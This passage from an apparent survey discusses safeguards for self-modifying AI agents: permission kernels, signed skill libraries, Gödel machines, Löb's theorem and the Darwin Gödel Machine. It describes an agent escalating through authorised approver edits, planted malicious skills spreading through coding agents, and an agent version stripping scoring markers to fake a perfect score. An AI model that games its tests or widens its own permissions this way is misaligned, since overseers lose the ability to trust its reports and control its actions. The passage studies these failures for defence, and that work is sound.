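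Tighter rules can still do harm. A rule that forbids all writing to the backup volume also stops the company from making new backups. An attacker who can feed the system false near misses might cause it to block urgent repairs. The lower notification threshold produces more messages, and people who get too many may stop reading them. If nobody ever loosens a rule, each change to the rules can only bring the system closer to refusing everything.

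It can also be hard to tell whether a change loosens or tightens the gate when a rule depends on a learned component. If someone retrains the program that assigns risk scores and the new version gives lower scores, more actions pass under the same threshold, so the gate is looser even though nobody has changed a rule. Soni's machine-checked results cover only the fixed logic, not the scoring program, and the models for the main parts are small, with between 72 and 291 states. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests.

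### Checking a change under the old rules

An agent might ask for both permission to delete backups and the deletion itself in a single request. If the gate applied the requested permission before checking the deletion, the request would authorise itself.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a "continuity kernel" that prevents this. The kernel is a small trusted program that decides which version of an agent's stored memories, settings and permissions is current. It checks every proposed change under the rules in force before the change, and computes the new permissions only after the check succeeds. An agent without the right to grant deletion rights therefore can't get such a grant approved by including it in a larger request.

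Each proposal also names the exact version it would alter. If the kernel accepts another change to that version first, it rejects the proposal as outdated. When the operator restores old data, the kernel brings back the old contents but keeps the current permissions. For example, restoring the settings from May doesn't bring back a right that the company revoked in June.

He and Yu tested every sequence of up to seven steps in a simplified model of the kernel. They found no violations in 2,808,230 states, and the model rejected 395,905 unauthorised attempts. This is good evidence about the protocol's logic, within the model's limits. The test doesn't cover faults in the underlying database, and the kernel can still accept a false memory if the rules allow it.

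The kernel also permits an agent to reach a bad result in several authorised steps. Suppose the rules let the agent edit the list of approvers. It could add a helper program to the list, and the helper could then approve the deletion. Both steps would pass, because the kernel checks each one under the rules in force at the time. To prevent this, the owner needs a stricter rule for changes to the rules themselves, such as Soni's requirement that a person accept any loosening of them.

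### Signed skill libraries

An agent can also change gradually, through what it saves for later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that update their own memories, tools and procedures, and points out that information can gain authority as an agent reuses it. For instance, a note that "old backup files are safe to prune" might be correct for one directory, but an agent that later turns it into a general procedure could delete the restore points in another.

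Many coding agents keep a library of "skills", here meaning small programs they wrote for earlier tasks. For each new task, an agent looks up similar skills and either runs one or writes a new one. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, planted malicious skills in such libraries. Agents read the planted skills as examples and copied the harmful code into their own new skills, even without running the originals. Comments in the planted skills encouraged this, for example by telling the agent to copy a passage verbatim.

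Across six models and 153 coding tasks, the agents added a malicious skill of their own in 20% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model. The libraries ended up with about five to nine times as many malicious skills as the attackers had planted. With three of the six models, the infection persisted even after the planted skills were removed, and Qwen3 still wrote malicious skills in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

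A warning in the agents' instructions reduced the rate to at most 6.7%. Since a model may not follow the warning, Wu and colleagues also propose a "signed-quarantine gate". Such a gate generally keeps a new skill away from other tasks until someone signs it with a trusted key. If agents can retrieve only signed skills, they can't use an unsigned infected copy as a template for more copies.

The gate can't prevent the first infection if a reviewer signs the planted skill by mistake, because that skill then looks like any other approved entry. The agent might also write an infected copy and run it within the same task, before anyone has decided whether to sign it. Quarantine reduces the damage from one such mistake by limiting the spread, but someone still has to recognise harmful code.

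If the system recorded which skills the agent had read when it wrote a new one, the operator could withdraw a bad skill together with everything derived from it. Zhu and Wang's ledger similarly revokes an agent's descendants. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether this kind of repair lasts once an agent resumes learning.

### Gödel machines

All these designs limit what a new version may do. A more ambitious approach requires proof that the new version is better before it replaces the old one. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has found such a proof.

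The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. While one part of the program works on its task, another searches through possible proofs. It looks for a proof of this statement:

the expected utility of switching to the new program now is greater than the expected utility of continuing to search.

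If the machine finds a proof that justifies switching to a new program, it switches. The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search, even though the search might find a still better program later. The machine may also rewrite the proof searcher under the same condition.

Because the machine must prove that a change is useful before making it, it never changes itself on a guess, but it also forgoes any improvement whose value it can't prove. This makes the design impractical for most changes to software that uses a language model, since nobody could write down enough about the model and its surroundings to prove that utility would increase. The guarantee also depends on the utility function. A machine whose utility function measured only free disk space could correctly prove that it should become better at deleting backups.

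### Löb's theorem

Even with a perfect description of the world, successors that also rely on proofs raise a logical difficulty, which comes from a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic and has a list of axioms that a program can generate. Proofs are finite texts, which we can encode as numbers, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Write Prov(P) for the statement "T has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

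If T proves "Prov(P) ⇒ P", then T proves P.

According to the theorem, T can prove "if T has a proof of P, then P is true" only when T can prove P itself. This is surprising, because the implication sounds like something T should be able to prove for every statement.

One proof uses a famous result of Kurt Gödel's, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "Prov(P) ⇒ P".
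2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom, and call the new system T*. In T*, P is false, so Prov(P) must be false too. T* therefore proves that T has no proof of P.
3. If T has no proof of P, adding "P is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So T* has just proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, T* is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

Now suppose an agent deletes files only after finding a proof in T that the deletion is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. The owner demands a proof, also in T, that everything the successor does will be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013. The natural argument would go like this:

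1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action a only if T has a proof that a is safe: "the successor does a" ⇒ Prov(Safe(a)).
2. The owner requires: "the successor does a" ⇒ Safe(a).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, the agent needs: Prov(Safe(a)) ⇒ Safe(a). It needs this for every a, because it can't know in advance which proofs the successor will find.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this for every a, then T also proves Safe(a) for every a.

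Those actions include deleting all three snapshots. But T can also prove that this deletion is unsafe, because it leaves no snapshot to restore. T would then be inconsistent, so its proofs would guarantee nothing. So if T is consistent, the agent can't establish in T the general principle it needs.

The theorem doesn't make the successor dangerous, and the agent can still prove that particular deletions are safe, as in the earlier proof about deleting snapshot a. It can also approve a successor for a simpler reason, such as that the successor has no means of deleting anything. But it can't justify a successor in general on the grounds that T's proofs are trustworthy. A Gödel machine would have the same problem if the value of a rewrite depended on trusting proofs that the new program hadn't found yet.

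### Ways round the theorem

One way to let an agent trust its successor is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Start with a system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀. We can build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. But each replacement uses up a level, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have at most 100 replacements in a row.

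Other researchers replaced proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can hold almost exact beliefs about its own probabilities without contradiction, but their result gives no practical way to compute them. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that learns to trust its own later beliefs about mathematics. Its guarantees concern the long run, so they offer an owner little assurance about the first hundred deletions.

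Yudkowsky also described a problem for agents that can fully trust their successors. If an agent can prove that its successor will retry a failed backup, it might leave the job to the successor. The successor could reason the same way about the next version, and no version would ever make the backup.

The most practical solution is a fixed external checker. The owner decides, on grounds outside T, to trust T and a program that checks proofs in T. The agent can then replace itself without proving anything about its successor, because the successor must send a proof with each action for the same checker to examine. The proof-carrying designs described earlier work this way. They rely on the owner's trust in T, which the agents don't have to derive themselves.

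The difficulty returns when someone wants to replace the checker, but a limited kind of replacement is possible. Write Old(p) for "the old checker accepts p", and New(p) likewise. The proposer can try to prove:

New(p) ⇒ Old(p), for every p.

This condition only compares what two programs accept. Proving it doesn't require proving that accepted statements are true, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. If the owner had good reason to trust the old checker, the new one is at least as safe. A repair that only makes a checker reject more would meet the condition, and so would a faster checker that gives the same answers. A checker that accepts additional proofs might still qualify if a program can translate each of them into a proof that the old checker accepts. Otherwise, a person has to decide whether to trust the new checker.

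### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive and has it propose and carry out a change to its own code, while the underlying language model stays the same. If the new version still works and can edit code, the system scores it on a set of programming problems and adds it to the archive. The system is more likely to pick agents with higher scores, but it keeps weaker ones available because a later improvement may build on them.

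The approach raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, from 20% to 50%, and on another benchmark, Polyglot, from 14.2% to 30.7%. No practical proof search could have found these improvements, because nobody can prove that a new editing tool will help a language model fix bugs.

A gate that admits versions by benchmark score certifies that each admitted version got a certain score on the benchmark's problems in the test environment. Predicting its performance on other problems requires a further assumption. The score also doesn't cover harms that the agent has no chance to cause in those problems. An agent could solve half of the programming problems and still delete /backups/active/ when a disk fills up.

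Choosing the version with the highest score also tends to overstate how good that version is. Suppose 80 versions each have an even chance of solving any given problem, and we test them on 200 problems. Their average score will be about 50%, but the best of them will probably score about 58% by luck alone. The gain from 20% to 50% was far too large for luck to explain. But a gate that admitted every change with a gain of a few points could admit many that did nothing or did slight harm. Testing the winner again on new problems would remove most of this error.

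A version can also improve its score by interfering with the measurement. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. Their scoring program relied on special markers in the agents' output to detect false claims. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

Soni's system guards against such errors by accepting a new version only if it gives more correct answers by an outside measure. The version can't alter the tests, the tests must be fresh, and the operator must be able to undo the change in one step. In a single run with a small model, accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected one candidate that had merely become more confident and another that had become less accurate. These safeguards make a higher score better evidence of improved ability. But as Chen and colleagues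 note, usefulness doesn't amount to permission, so a version that scores higher should receive no more authority than its predecessor had.
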